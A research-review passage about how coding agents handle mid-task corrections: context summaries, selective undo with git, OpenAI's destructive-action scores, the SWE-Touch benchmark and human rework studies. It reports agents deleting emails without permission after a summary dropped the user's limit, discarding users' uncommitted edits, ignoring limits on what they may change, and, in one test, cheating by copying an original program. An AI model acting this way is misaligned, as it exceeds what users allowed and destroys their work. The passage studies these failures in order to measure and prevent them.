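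An agent can do more than the user allowed when it loses the instruction that set the limit. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation in which Summer Yue lost control of her email agent. They told an agent running OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it never deleted anything before the harness summarised the conversation. Afterwards the user sent a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

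The instruction remained in 25 of the 100 summaries. By these figures, the agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing (37%) and in two of the 25 where it remained (8%). *Governance Decay* (2026) reports a similar split for rules set by an organisation. Agents broke a rule in 38% of runs when the summary omitted it and in none when the summary kept it. In one test, the researchers put the missing rule back into an otherwise identical summary, and violations fell from 60% to zero. This is good evidence that the missing text caused the violations, at least for the models and rules in these tests.

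Losing the record of the work seems to matter less, because most of the work is still on disk and the agent can read the files again. Salle and colleagues forced summaries at different points in long tasks, and the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed. But on a test of reproducing research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 0.60 when the harness summarised late and 0.38 when it summarised early and often. In OpenAI's own tests of Codex in 2025, performance also fell as the number of summaries in a session grew, according to Tibo, and the team changed the software to avoid summarising earlier summaries. The database index in the order service is harder to rediscover than a file, because an agent that has forgotten adding it might never look for it.

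The reasons behind a piece of work are more easily lost, because developers and agents often leave them out of the files. An agent that no longer knows why it wrote an odd-looking function might delete it as a leftover when a correction sends it back to that file. This is conjecture, since no experiment has compared how much valid code an agent discards with and without the reasons for it. In the closest experiment, Salle and colleagues removed the model's earlier reasoning before the harness wrote the summary. GPT-5.4's score on the research-paper test fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Opus 4.6's didn't fall. But the test scored the finished work and didn't record what either model had discarded.

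Summaries can't explain every broken limit. In another of Salle and colleagues' tests, agents had to rebuild a program without copying the original, and those that cheated started doing so before the first summary. A new correction is also safe from being lost at first, because it is the latest message. Limits the user set earlier are at greater risk. For example, a developer might say "leave the tests alone" in the first hour and correct the design in the third, and the agent may then rewrite the tests to match the new design.

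Wang and colleagues found that restating the user's limit in the first message after the summary reduced unauthorised deletions from 30 sessions in 100 to 13. Their results also suggest that the summary is a poor place to keep such limits. Summaries alone preserved an average of 17% of them, while a separate list that the software attached to each summary preserved more than 90%.

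## Undoing the agent's work without erasing the user's

The fifth premise is that some of the loss is unrecoverable or falls on someone else's work. "Undo that" is the correction most likely to make this premise true, because it tells the agent to remove something from files the user may also have been editing. *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports that users had changed the project themselves in 59.0% of the recorded SWE-chat sessions. OpenAI's tests suggest that its models have become much better at removing exactly their own work, but the models are still poor at sparing the user's work while they do it. GPT-5.5 scored 0.57 out of 1 on this measure.

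### One file, two authors

Suppose that the developer of the order service types "Undo that", meaning the new reply format, when the file looks like this:

```
1  def list_orders(customer):
2      if customer is None:
3          raise Error("Please sign in to see your orders")
4      orders = find_orders(customer)
5      return {"orders": orders, "count": len(orders)}
```

In the last commit, the message on line 3 was "Bad request" and line 5 returned the plain list. The developer has since reworded line 3, the agent has rewritten line 5, and nobody has committed either edit. A correct undo restores line 5 and leaves line 3 alone. Git can't work this out by itself, because it doesn't record who typed an uncommitted line. The agent can go back in several ways, with different results for the developer:

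| What the agent does | Line 5 (agent's) | Line 3 (developer's) | Developer's uncommitted edits in other files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restores the file (`git restore`) | Undone | Lost | Kept |
| Resets the folder (`git reset --hard`) | Undone | Lost | Lost |
| Stashes all changes (`git stash`) | Removed, copy saved | Removed, copy saved | Removed, copies saved |
| Applies an inverse patch of its own edit | Undone | Kept | Kept |

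Restoring the file and resetting the folder both destroy the new wording, unless the developer's text editor still has it in its undo history. But if the developer had staged the new wording (marked it for inclusion in the next commit) before the agent changed line 5, `git restore` would go back to the staged version, removing the agent's change and keeping the new wording. A hard reset would discard the staged version too.

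Stashing is safer because Git saves the uncommitted changes in a hidden commit before returning the files to the last commit. The developer's wording disappears from the file, but `git stash pop` brings it back. The same command also brings back the wrapped reply, because the stash holds both edits. A developer who doesn't know about the stash may think the wording is gone, and if the agent later deletes the stash, recovering the wording takes specialist commands.

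An inverse patch is a list of changes that turns the agent's version of a passage back into the earlier one. It gives the right result only if it reverses the agent's edit alone. If the agent asks Git for the differences between the file and the last commit, the patch will contain the user's edit as well as the agent's, and reversing it will restore the file to that commit, erasing both.

A correct patch can still fail to apply, because the surrounding lines it lists must match the file. If the developer reworded line 3 after the agent edited line 5, the agent's saved patch still lists the old wording, "Bad request", as a neighbouring line, so Git rejects the patch and changes nothing. This protects the developer's wording, as long as the agent doesn't then use a cruder command.

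Committing the agent's edit first doesn't necessarily separate it from the developer's. If the agent commits the whole file, the commit includes both edits and reverting it removes both, though the developer's wording can still be recovered.

### Selective undo

Selective undo means reversing chosen changes while keeping the others. For text files, an agent or its harness can do it in four steps:

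1. Save the file's content immediately before and immediately after each edit the agent makes.
2. When the user asks for an undo, work out the changes that would turn the "after" copy back into the "before" copy.
3. Merge those changes into the file as it stands now, passage by passage.
4. Ask the user about any passage that someone has changed since the agent's edit and that the undo would also change.

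The third step is a three-way merge, the method Git uses to combine two people's work. It compares the "before", "after" and current versions of each passage. If the current version matches the "after" copy, nobody has changed the passage since the agent did, and the merge restores the "before" version. If the "before" and "after" copies match, the agent never changed the passage, and the merge keeps the current version. If all three differ, there is a conflict. The last row of this table shows a hypothetical case in which the developer had renamed the `count` field to `total`.

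| Passage | Before the agent's edit | After it | Now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error message | "Bad request" | "Bad request" | "Please sign in to see your orders" | Keep the current message |
| Reply | Plain list | Wrapped, with `count` | Wrapped, with `count` | Put back the plain list |
| Reply, with the field renamed | Plain list | Wrapped, with `count` | Wrapped, with `total` | Ask |

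In the last case, the developer might want the plain list back, or might have decided to keep the wrapper after improving it. The agent can't tell which from the files, but the developer, who has just typed "Undo that", can answer in a few seconds.

The agent's harness has to save a copy of the file before and after every edit the agent makes. Suppose the agent edits line 5, the developer rewords line 3, and the agent then edits line 5 again. If the harness kept only the copy from before the first edit and the copy from after the second, the developer's rewording would look like part of the agent's work, and the undo would erase it.

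Selective undo has limits even when the records are complete. A merge compares text and can't detect that one piece of code depends on another. If the developer had written a report in another file that reads the `count` field, the merge would succeed but the report would stop working. The agent should therefore run the tests and search for other uses of the field before it finishes. Selective undo also depends on knowing what the agent changed, and a shell command that reformats 50 files leaves no copies of the originals unless something saved them first. Nor does a merge remove the database index. The agent would have to do that with a separate command, after checking that nobody else had started to rely on the index.

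To undo a one-line edit, the agent needs none of this machinery because it can retype the old line. Undoing changes gets harder as the session gets longer. After hundreds of edits and several summaries of the conversation, the model may no longer be able to tell from its context which changes were its own.

### Training a model to leave the user's edits alone

In the card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI reports that its Codex models were more likely to attempt data-destructive actions when they encountered edits a user had made during the run. Direct edits are one of the kinds of correction described earlier, so the report supports part of the complaint, and it comes from an agent developer. "More likely" also implies a comparison with runs in which the models encountered no such edits, and the fourth premise requires that comparison.

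But OpenAI published neither rate and didn't describe the comparison. The effect could be large or small, and the runs with user edits may have differed in other ways. OpenAI didn't explain the effect either. An agent that finds changes it didn't make may mistake them for damage and restore the last state it recognises. The user's edit might also cause the agent's next patch to fail, which in some older Codex sessions led the model to delete the file and create it again.

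OpenAI responded by training GPT-5.3-Codex with reinforcement learning, in which rewards strengthen the behaviour that earned them. While GPT-5.3-Codex worked, a second model played a user and made conflicting edits. GPT-5.3-Codex was rewarded if it finished the run without reverting them. OpenAI also added instructions to the command-line version of Codex, telling the model to clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

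This reward teaches only part of what "undo that" requires. A model could earn it by never reverting anything, but a user who asks for an undo needs the agent to revert its own changes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes later training in which agents had to do this at the end of long runs while protecting a simulated user's work. The card calls that work "implicit", which presumably means that nobody told the agent which changes belonged to the user. OpenAI added the training because, it warns, destructive actions can be particularly common when an agent has to revert or clean up files in a workspace that users or other agents are still changing.

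### What the scores show

OpenAI built its destructive-action evaluation to check whether the first round of training had worked. It measures how well a model preserves a user's changes and avoids destructive actions. The GPT-5.5 card adds two measures from harder tests based on long runs, in which the agent has to revert its own work. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Perfect reversion | User work preserved |
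|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

The training for GPT-5.3-Codex seems to have improved the behaviour it rewarded, since avoidance rose from 0.76 to 0.88. But the model did worse than its predecessor at reverting its own work. Perfect reversion fell to 0.01, and less of the user's work survived. Reluctance to revert anything could explain the first result but not the second. Whatever the cause, training the model to leave a user's edits alone during ordinary work didn't teach it to separate them from its own when it had to undo something.

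Most of the rise in perfect reversion, from 0.18 for GPT-5.4 Thinking to 0.52 for GPT-5.5, probably comes from GPT-5.5 removing its own changes more thoroughly, which doesn't make the user's work safer. OpenAI doesn't define its two reversion measures, but the natural reading is that "perfect reversion" is the share of runs in which the agent removed all its own work and nothing else, and "user work preserved" is the share in which the user's work survived, whatever happened to the agent's. On that reading, GPT-5.4 Thinking reverted perfectly in about a third of the runs in which it spared the user's work, and GPT-5.5 did so in about nine-tenths. The share of runs in which the user's work survived rose only from 53% to 57%, so the user still lost something in 43% of GPT-5.5's runs.

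GPT-5.5 also scored much better in the general test (0.90) than at preserving the user's work during a reversion (0.57). This gap is consistent with undo requests being more dangerous than ordinary tasks in the same folder. But the reversion tests use longer, deliberately difficult runs, and an ordinary task at the end of those runs might have gone badly too. Isolating the effect of the request would require continuing the same run twice, once with "undo that" and once with an unrelated instruction.

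The measures leave out several things that matter to the fifth premise:

- They don't show how much the user lost. One reworded message and a day's work could count the same.
- They don't distinguish work that the user could recover from work that was gone for good.
- OpenAI doesn't report how often the agent asked before acting, although asking is what its own instructions call for when edits conflict.

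OpenAI also trained the models on situations much like the ones in the tests, so the scores may overstate how well the models would do in real workspaces, which contain arrangements that no simulated user has produced.

When OpenAI had GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 continue the same set of employees' coding sessions, GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more overall. OpenAI lists acting as though existing work was the model's own and ignoring the user's limits on what it could change among the behaviours that increased. Nearly all of this was low in severity, and severe cases made up 0.01% for both models. But an agent that mistakes the developer's work for its own will remove it when the developer says "undo that", even if it follows the rule to revert only its own changes.

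### Later models

In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI describes the general test as measuring whether a model can finish a task without overwriting user changes and data that testers planted in its way. The card has no reversion scores, but it adds the combined measure mentioned earlier, which also requires the agent to finish the task.

| Model | Avoids overwriting | Avoids overwriting and finishes the task |
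|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

If these figures are shares of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol overwrote the planted changes in 17% of runs, kept them but failed the task in 39%, and kept them and completed the task in 44%.

Sol may be no more careless than GPT-5.5, despite its lower avoidance score. OpenAI tested and released its earlier models with extra instructions to be cautious, but trained the GPT-5.6 models to do without them. If GPT-5.5 had those instructions in this comparison, they might account for the whole five-point difference. The difference would still affect users, because they too would be running Sol without the instructions.

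OpenAI doesn't list the test among its safety and alignment evaluations for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The GPT-5.6 card includes the test under model safety, but the model safety sections of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from October, don't. The GPT-5.6 scores therefore can't be extended to those models.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a different test of destructive behaviour, in workplace applications for email, messaging, sales and project management. The tasks contain traps such as ambiguous instructions and easily confused items, but every task has a safe solution. GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. When the models also had OpenAI's standard policy on when to pause for the user's approval, neither took a destructive action.

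That is encouraging, and the mistake is similar, since an agent that deletes the wrong one of two similar records has also misjudged what belongs to the task. But a record in a sales program normally has a name and an owner, while an uncommitted line in a shared file has neither, so a model that handles the records perfectly could still run `git restore` on the file and discard the user's edits.

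The Astra card also suggests that OpenAI could run the missing comparison, which is between two user messages rather than two models. The obstacle was recovering each task's files as well as its conversation, and OpenAI did that for 54,218 past Codex tasks to compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73.

### When the user's edit is wrong

OpenAI trains its agents on the assumption that a user's edit deserves protection. But sometimes the edit is a mistake, and the agent can't do what the user asked without changing it. Tan and colleagues built SWE-Touch to test agents in this situation.

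The benchmark's main test uses 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs with tests that show whether an agent has fixed them. The researchers had three models attempt each task and noted which passages of code the attempts had in common. A separate agent then wrote a plausible but wrong edit, averaging seven lines, in or near one of those passages. The edit alone had to fail the tests, the known correct repair had to pass them, and the two together had to fail. An agent therefore can't succeed by making the standard repair and leaving the user's edit in place.

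When the agent under test reads or changes the affected code, the software inserts the wrong edit and sends a message presenting it as the user's. It does this up to three times, so the simulated user may put the edit back if the agent removes it. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs. Of the tasks a model solved in most of its runs alone, the last column gives the percentage it still solved in most runs with the wrong edits.

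| Model | Alone | With the wrong edits | Still solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% | 96.0% |
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% | 95.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% | 78.1% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7% | 66.2% | 78.3% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2% | 70.3% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% | 81.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.7% | 68.3% | 83.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3% | 64.3% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2% | 40.7% | 60.8% |

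Some of these losses are due to chance. Tasks went from solved to unsolved about three times as often as they went the other way. If chance changes results equally often in both directions, it accounts for roughly a third of the losses.

The two strongest models were less reliable on longer tasks. On 25 tasks from DeepSWE, a harder benchmark, Opus 4.8 fell from 56% to 46% and GPT 5.5 from 64% to 56%. Each task was run twice, so these drops amount to five and four runs, and only weakly suggest that long tasks make conflicting edits harder to handle.

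Tan and colleagues also ran controls to separate the possible causes of the damage. In one, the simulated user made small edits that fitted the task, and the average success rate of seven models fell by only 0.1 points, so the mere presence of someone else's edit didn't disrupt the agents. The helpful edits may not have survived, though, because an agent could overwrite one and still pass the tests.

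In other runs with four models, the researchers sent the messages without the edits, or made the edits without the messages. Messages alone had little consistent effect. Silent edits lowered every model's score by 1.0 to 9.5 points. Compared with silent edits, edits with messages slightly raised GLM 5.1's score and slightly lowered the other three. Most of these differences are only a few tasks out of 200, but they don't suggest that announcing an edit is enough to make an agent handle it well.

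### How agents fail with a conflicting edit

The researchers audited runs that failed with the wrong edits although the model had solved the same task alone. As noted earlier, 63.3% of these runs ended with the user's faulty code still in place. In another 13.9%, the agent replaced the faulty code with code that was also wrong, and in 11.6% it dealt with only part of the conflict. A further 5.5% failed because the agent's changes missed the point of the task.

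The usual mistake varied by model. Keeping the faulty code accounted for more than 70% of these failures for both MiniMax models and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but only 17.2% for Opus 4.8, which more often removed the code and then wrote a bad replacement. Models that more readily changed the user's code tended to lose less overall, with a rank correlation of 0.80 across the nine models (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). With so few models, general ability could explain much of this correlation, since a better model is more likely both to notice a bad edit and to fix it.

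In a smaller sample of runs, Tan and colleagues looked at what agents did after the user's last edit. GPT 5.5 removed or replaced the edit in 90% of these runs, Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.6 in 80%, and GLM 5.1 in 60%. Of all the runs in which an agent acted against the edit, 28% still failed.

GPT-5.5 scored about 0.9 for avoiding destructive actions in OpenAI's evaluation and overrode the user's edit in 90% of the SWE-Touch sample. Both count as good results, because OpenAI's evaluation rewards keeping the user's edit and SWE-Touch rewards removing one that blocks the task. OpenAI also gave its model cautious instructions, while Tan and colleagues used a minimal harness in which agents worked only through shell commands. The model may be good at judging which edits to keep, or it may follow whichever pressure is stronger in each setting. Finding out would require one test that includes both helpful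 and harmful edits and scores whether each edit survived as well as whether the task succeeded.

SWE-Touch also penalizes agents too heavily for deferring to the user. A user who repeats an edit after the agent removes it probably wants it there. In real work, a considerate agent would stop and explain that the edit breaks the feature the user asked for. In SWE-Touch, the simulated user sends messages only when the agent touches the affected code, so pausing to ask would not help the agent. Tan and colleagues suggest that future training should reward agents for seeking clarification and keeping compatible edits, so that they neither accept nor revert everything a user changes.

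## How people rework after instructions change

Users who complain that an agent rebuilt too much usually have some idea of what a competent person would have done. Studies of programmers and writers show that people also discard and redo a great deal of their work. But these studies rarely record whether the discarded work was still good, so we can't use them to estimate how much good work a person would have needlessly discarded in the agent's place.

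### How often programmers go back

Programmers often return code to an earlier state, which researchers call backtracking. Yoon and Myers (2014), in *A longitudinal study of programmers' backtracking*, analysed 1,460 hours of editing logs from 21 people. They tracked each element of a program, such as a statement or a function, and found 15,095 cases where one went back to an earlier form, or about one every six minutes. These changes ranged in size from a single character to thousands.

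In 9.5% of cases the programmer needed selective undo because the editor's ordinary undo command, which reverses edits starting with the latest, would not have worked. If the developer of the order service rewrites the date function, then edits the reply format, and then wants only the old date function back, ordinary undo would remove the format edit first. The logs contain roughly one such case per recorded hour.

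Programmers did 34% of their backtracking by manually deleting code or retyping the old version. Even if this included every selective case, which the undo command couldn't handle, programmers still did about a quarter of all backtracking manually when they could have used undo. An agent that retypes an old line instead of using a special tool is therefore doing what programmers often do.

The study matters most for the fourth premise, that the correction causes extra loss. Programmers undo their own changes so often that corrections from other people are unlikely to explain most of this backtracking, although editing logs don't record why someone made a change.

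The rate itself doesn't transfer to agents, because backtracking isn't the same as unnecessary loss. In the worked example, Agent C's reset would count as backtracking because it returned the files to an earlier state, but Agent B's rewrite of 140 valid lines would not, because the new versions had never existed before. A programmer who tries a different number and then restores the old one has backtracked without losing anything of value.

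### Rework after requirements change

Customers often change what they want during a software project, which is closer to a mid-task correction. The results are hard to compare, partly because the literature has no clear definition of "rework", as *A method of assessing rework for implementing software requirements changes* points out. Rework can range from editing a few modules to changing the design of the whole system.

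A software company with offices in England and Ireland recorded the requirements changes on a government project that ran from April 2009 to August 2010. Only 40 of the 240 requirements the project delivered never changed. The project took 4,222 days of effort, and 282 changes accounted for 2,405.5 of them (57%). The company and the customer agreed on the cost of each change and tried to agree on whether it was an opportunity to add something or the repair of a defect in the specification. The table leaves out one 30-day change that followed a market trend.

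| Type of change | Days of effort | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity to add something | 1,677 | 70.6% |
| Defect in the specification | 559 | 23.5% |
| The two sides couldn't agree | 139.5 | 5.9% |

The first row is mostly work that the change itself required, because the customer wanted something new. The second row is closer to avoidable rework, since a better specification would have prevented it. The labels affected the customer's bill, so both sides had a reason to argue over them.

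The project manager also judged how easily the team could have discovered each change earlier. Some were practically impossible to foresee, such as a new list of web browsers that the system had to support. The manager put 26% of the changes from the customer's organisation in that group, compared with 2% of those from the specification.

These measures classify effort by whether the change was avoidable, but the complaint about agents concerns how they respond to a change. Effort counts as avoidable even if the team handled a needless change perfectly, and as forced even if the team discarded good code while making a necessary one. Twelve of the changes only dropped a requirement, and the project recorded them as taking no effort, so the figures leave out any work already done on those requirements.

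In this project, the more a requirement was tied to other requirements, the more its changes tended to cost relative to the original estimate (rank correlation 0.59). This suggests that a correction might legitimately spread when it changes something that other requirements are tied to. Even so, 31% of the requirements accounted for 80% of the cost of change.

The defence company Raytheon measured avoidable rework more directly. In 1988 it began a programme to improve its software development, and it sorted the costs of six large projects into four groups: doing the work right the first time, checking it, preventing mistakes, and rework. Rework was the extra cost of not doing the work right the first time, and included fixing defects and repeating tests. It averaged about 41% of project costs in the two years before the programme and about 20% in the two years after it started.

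Much of the saving came from inspecting designs and code earlier. The cost of fixing faults that engineers found only when they combined the parts of a system fell to about a fifth of its previous level, while the cost of fixing faults during design and coding rose slightly. This suggests that a large part of the original rework was avoidable, but the measurement is rough. Project leaders divided their costs among the groups by judgement, and it took five attempts to make their definitions consistent. The rework group also included engineering changes, some of which customers may have requested.

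Raytheon's managers wondered whether costs were just moving from one group to another. Productivity rose by about 170% over roughly the same period, so that is unlikely to be the full explanation. Still, Raytheon measured the cost of correcting faulty work, but not how much good work engineers threw out while correcting it.

### How experienced writers revise

Experience affects how much people change their work, and more experienced writers seem to make larger revisions. Sommers (1980), in *Revision Strategies of Student Writers and Experienced Adult Writers*, compared 20 first-year university students with 20 journalists, editors and academics. Each person wrote three essays and rewrote each one twice. Sommers classified every change as a deletion, substitution, addition or reordering, and noted whether it affected a word, a phrase, a sentence or a whole idea. She also interviewed the writers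 about their revisions.

The students mostly replaced and removed words. They noticed when they had repeated a word but not when they had repeated an idea. When asked why they hadn't changed more, they typically said they "knew something larger was wrong" but didn't think moving words around would help. The experienced writers looked first for the shape of the argument and made changes at every level. One described revising as "taking apart what I have written and putting it back together again". Another might cross out three pages, write two, and cross out a fourth.

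A large revision is therefore not in itself a sign of poor judgement, and a small one can mean the reviser missed the real problem. An agent that corrects the code but leaves the documentation out of date may have made the same mistake.

However, Sommers's writers were developing their own ideas, and nobody gave them new instructions partway through. Her categories also don't show whether a deleted passage was good. An experienced writer can delete a sound paragraph because it no longer fits the argument, but a programmer who deletes a working function for a similar reason may break something that depends on it.

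The difference between the groups may also have less to do with ability than it seems. Sommers thought the students were doing what their teachers had taught them. *Revision Strategies of Basic and Competent Writers* reports that weaker writers had the same strategies as competent ones but used them differently. The competent writers made series of revisions in which one change led to another, while the weaker writers made isolated changes. The difficulty of producing text at all and a belief that writing takes two drafts seemed to hold the weaker writers back.

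### The argument against full rewrites

The best-known advice among programmers on this subject comes from the programmer Joel Spolsky, whose *Things You Should Never Do, Part I* (Joel on Software, 2000) argues that a company should never throw away a working program and rewrite it from scratch. His main example is Netscape, which made one of the first popular web browsers. The company decided to rewrite its code after releasing version 4.0. It never released a version 5.0, and version 6.0 took almost three years to reach its first public test, while Netscape's market share fell sharply.

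Spolsky argues that rewriting old code throws away the knowledge it contains. A function may look messy because it has accumulated fixes, some perhaps only a couple of characters long, for faults that took weeks of real use to find, such as a failure when a user pulls out a floppy disk too early. The people rewriting the code often didn't write the original, so they are likely to repeat its mistakes. He thinks programmers want to rewrite anyway because code is harder to read than to write, and they assume code they don't understand is bad.

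Netscape is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Microsoft was distributing a free browser with Windows during the same years, so Netscape might have lost its users whatever it did with its code. The rewrite also succeeded eventually, though too late for Netscape. The Mozilla project built Firefox on the rewritten code, and after its release in 2004 it became one of the most widely used browsers.

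Another of Spolsky's examples suggests that much of the danger of a rewrite comes from having no working version to fall back on. Microsoft once tried to rewrite Word and gave up. It lost money, but it had kept developing the old version and still had a product to sell. An agent could likewise build the new version beside the old one and delete nothing until the new one works.

Programmers can also replace old code gradually. Landley (2007), in *Reply to "Things You Should Never Do, Part I"*, mostly agrees with Spolsky and notes that Linux kernel developers tend to evolve old code into new code. Slashdot's *Lessons From Six Software Rewrite Stories* introduces a review by Herb Caudill, who argues that a company with an ageing program has more than two options. Spolsky describes a project on which his team spent several months reorganising a program without throwing away working code.

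Spolsky's argument has an exception that covers much of what agents discard. He sees nothing wrong with ripping up a function written last week after thinking of a better algorithm. Code an agent has written during a task is usually newer than that, and no customer has found faults in it yet. The argument therefore has little bearing on Agent B's 140 lines. It applies much more strongly to code that existed before the task, like the code Codex CLI rewrote to match an outdated instruction file.

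### Where the comparison with people breaks down

No study found so far gives people and agents the same half-finished work and the same correction, then compares how much valid work each discards. Any prediction about agents based on human behaviour has to allow for several differences between them. Some could make agents discard more valid work than people would, and others less.

A programmer who throws away 400 lines and rebuilds may lose days of work, and so has a strong reason to look for a smaller repair. An agent can write 400 lines in minutes, though the user pays for the computing and has to review the result. We should therefore expect agents to rebuild more than people do. The refactoring experiment is consistent with this, but it had no human participants and didn't test whether agents rebuild less when rebuilding takes more time or money. The agent's speed also only makes its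 own code easy to replace, and the user's 60 handwritten lines would take the user as long as ever to rewrite.

People also remember why they made a choice, though less reliably than those making the comparison tend to assume. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber examined 10,000 recorded sessions by 85 programmers. The programmer started coding within a minute of resuming work in only 10% of the sessions. Programmers probably spent some of that delay recovering what they had known before the break, although they may also have been planning the next step.

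An agent may have a better record of its earlier reasoning than a person would while that reasoning is still in its context, but it may have a worse one once the harness has summarised that context. If forgetting the reasons for earlier work leads to needless rebuilding, agents should compare worst with people late in long sessions, though nobody has tested this.

People may cling to work because of the effort they put into it. One of Sommers's experienced writers had a rule against falling in love with a first or second draft, and found that the attachment faded after a day or two. An agent doesn't regret lost time, so it may discard work more readily. The experiments with false complaints offer some support for this, because agents defended their own recent work less often than inherited work. We might expect a person to do the opposite.

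Saving effort is only one reason people keep what they have. James (1987), in a thesis on student writers, notes that existing text can become so prominent that it stops them from thinking of alternatives. The same thing could sometimes make an agent rebuild too little, since its earlier work usually stays in its context. The reasoning models that went back to the old problem after an update may be an example.

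If Spolsky is right that people rewrite code because reading it is tedious, agents should rebuild less than people do, since they can read a whole file in seconds. However, an agent can read a line quickly without learning why someone added it, so it could still mistake an old fix for clutter. Which effect is stronger is also untested.

A direct comparison would need to let each person do the first half of the task. A programmer who inherited an agent's half-finished files would have no memory of the earlier choices and no effort invested in them, so the experiment would remove two of the differences it was meant to study. Researchers could record the people with editing logs like those Yoon and Myers used, and the agents with a tool such as FlightRecorder, which Dick, Bliem and colleagues built to save agents' edits together with the chat history. FlightRecorder takes a snapshot only when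 the agent pauses its editing, so it would miss any code the agent wrote and deleted before pausing. The researchers would have to record every edit, or the agents would appear to discard less than they did.

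## When to repair the work and when to start again

After a correction, someone has to decide how much of the work to keep and, separately, whether to keep the conversation. When the developer of the order service types "Keep the existing API", there are four ways to continue:

| | Keep the files | Go back to the last commit |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep the conversation** | The model restores the plain list and leaves the rest alone | The model writes the feature again, with its old code still in context |
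| **Start a new conversation** | The model reads the files with a fresh context, then restores the plain list | The model writes the feature again with a fresh context |

If the developer keeps the conversation but discards the files, the model may repeat the mistake, because its wrapped reply is still in the conversation. If the developer keeps the files but starts a new conversation, the correction has to name the plain list, because the new conversation doesn't include it. None of the four options removes the database index.

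### Repairing a plan or making a new one

Researchers in automated planning studied a similar choice long before language models could write code. A planning program searches for a series of actions that leads from the current state of the world to a goal. If the world or the goal changes partway through, the program can adapt its existing plan (plan repair) or make a new plan without trying to keep the old one (replanning).

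Replanning is less drastic than restarting the work. A planner begins from the current state, so if the date function already exists, the new plan doesn't need to create it. An agent that resets the folder before replanning has to create the function again.

Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, compared the two strategies by how much of the old plan each preserved. Their measure counts the actions that appear in only one of the two plans:

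*distance = actions only in the old plan + actions only in the new plan*

Suppose the agent's plan for the order service had five actions: write a date function, index the database, wrap the reply, document the wrapper and test the filter. A repaired plan drops the wrapper and its documentation and adds "return the plain list", so its distance is 2 + 1 = 3. A new plan might keep only the test, dropping the other four actions and adding three: install a date library, filter the orders in memory and return the plain list. Its distance is 4 + 3 = 7.

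Fox and colleagues found that repairing a plan preserved more of it than replanning and took less computing. Tewari (2026) gives some of their figures in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*. In one set of delivery problems, repair changed 8.9% of the actions in the plan's first step, while replanning changed 66.0%. In some cases, replanning kept only 15–20% of the original plan. The advantage of repair grew with the size of the problem.

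This distance doesn't measure lost work. Replacing an action that the agent hasn't carried out yet loses nothing, and including the single action "reset the folder" in a new plan would add only 1 to the distance but could destroy everything.

In *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made flights, hotels or attractions unavailable in travel itineraries that a traveller had accepted, then compared three ways to fix the plan. In replanning, a language model extracted the traveller's requirements and a constraint solver built a new itinerary. In structured repair, a program without a language model replaced the part of the plan around the failure, and widened the repair if that didn't work. In direct editing, a language model changed the itinerary item by item. The table gives the most successful version of each method.

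| Method | Success, one disruption | Itinerary kept | Success, several disruptions | Itinerary kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replanning | 97.0% | 65% | 93.0% | 57% |
| Structured repair | 96.8% | 93% | 89.0% | 87% |
| Direct editing | 88.6% | 92% | 75.5% | 87% |

With one disruption, replanning gained almost nothing over repair and changed about six more items per trip. With several disruptions, it succeeded slightly more often but replaced over 40% of the itinerary. The "kept" figures cover only successful revisions, but the gap was just as wide on trips that both replanning and structured repair revised successfully.

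For a single disruption, direct editing, which made small changes, used about 20,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) per trip, while replanning used about 1,000. The replanner made large changes, but it had no instruction to stay close to the old itinerary, so planning afresh doesn't necessarily cause such changes.

### Why reuse can be harder than it looks

Nebel and Koehler (1995) proved in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* that, in the worst case, having an old plan to work from doesn't make it any faster to find a new one. If the planner also has to keep as much of the old plan as possible, the problem can become harder than planning from scratch, because the planner must find a plan that works and also show that no other working plan would keep more.

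The result is compatible with Fox and colleagues' experiments, because a method with no worst-case guarantee can still be faster on most problems. An agent also doesn't have to preserve the greatest possible amount of work, since a repair that keeps nearly all of it is usually good enough.

More importantly, the proof concerns the effort of finding a plan, which is only part of the cost of changing course:

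*total cost = finding the new plan + carrying it out + undoing what no longer fits*

Suppose an agent needs three minutes to work out a repair and one minute to think of a new design, but the new design requires a different database index that takes two hours to build. The repair takes longer to plan but much less time overall. The proof is therefore no reason for an agent to discard finished work, especially if its new plan would begin by undoing things.

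### How far the damage spreads

Tewari's paper models mathematically when repair stops being worthwhile. It measures damage as the share of the remaining actions that are broken or depend on a broken one. The best choice is to repair the plan if damage is below some threshold and to replan if it is above, or to give up if even a new plan would not be worthwhile.
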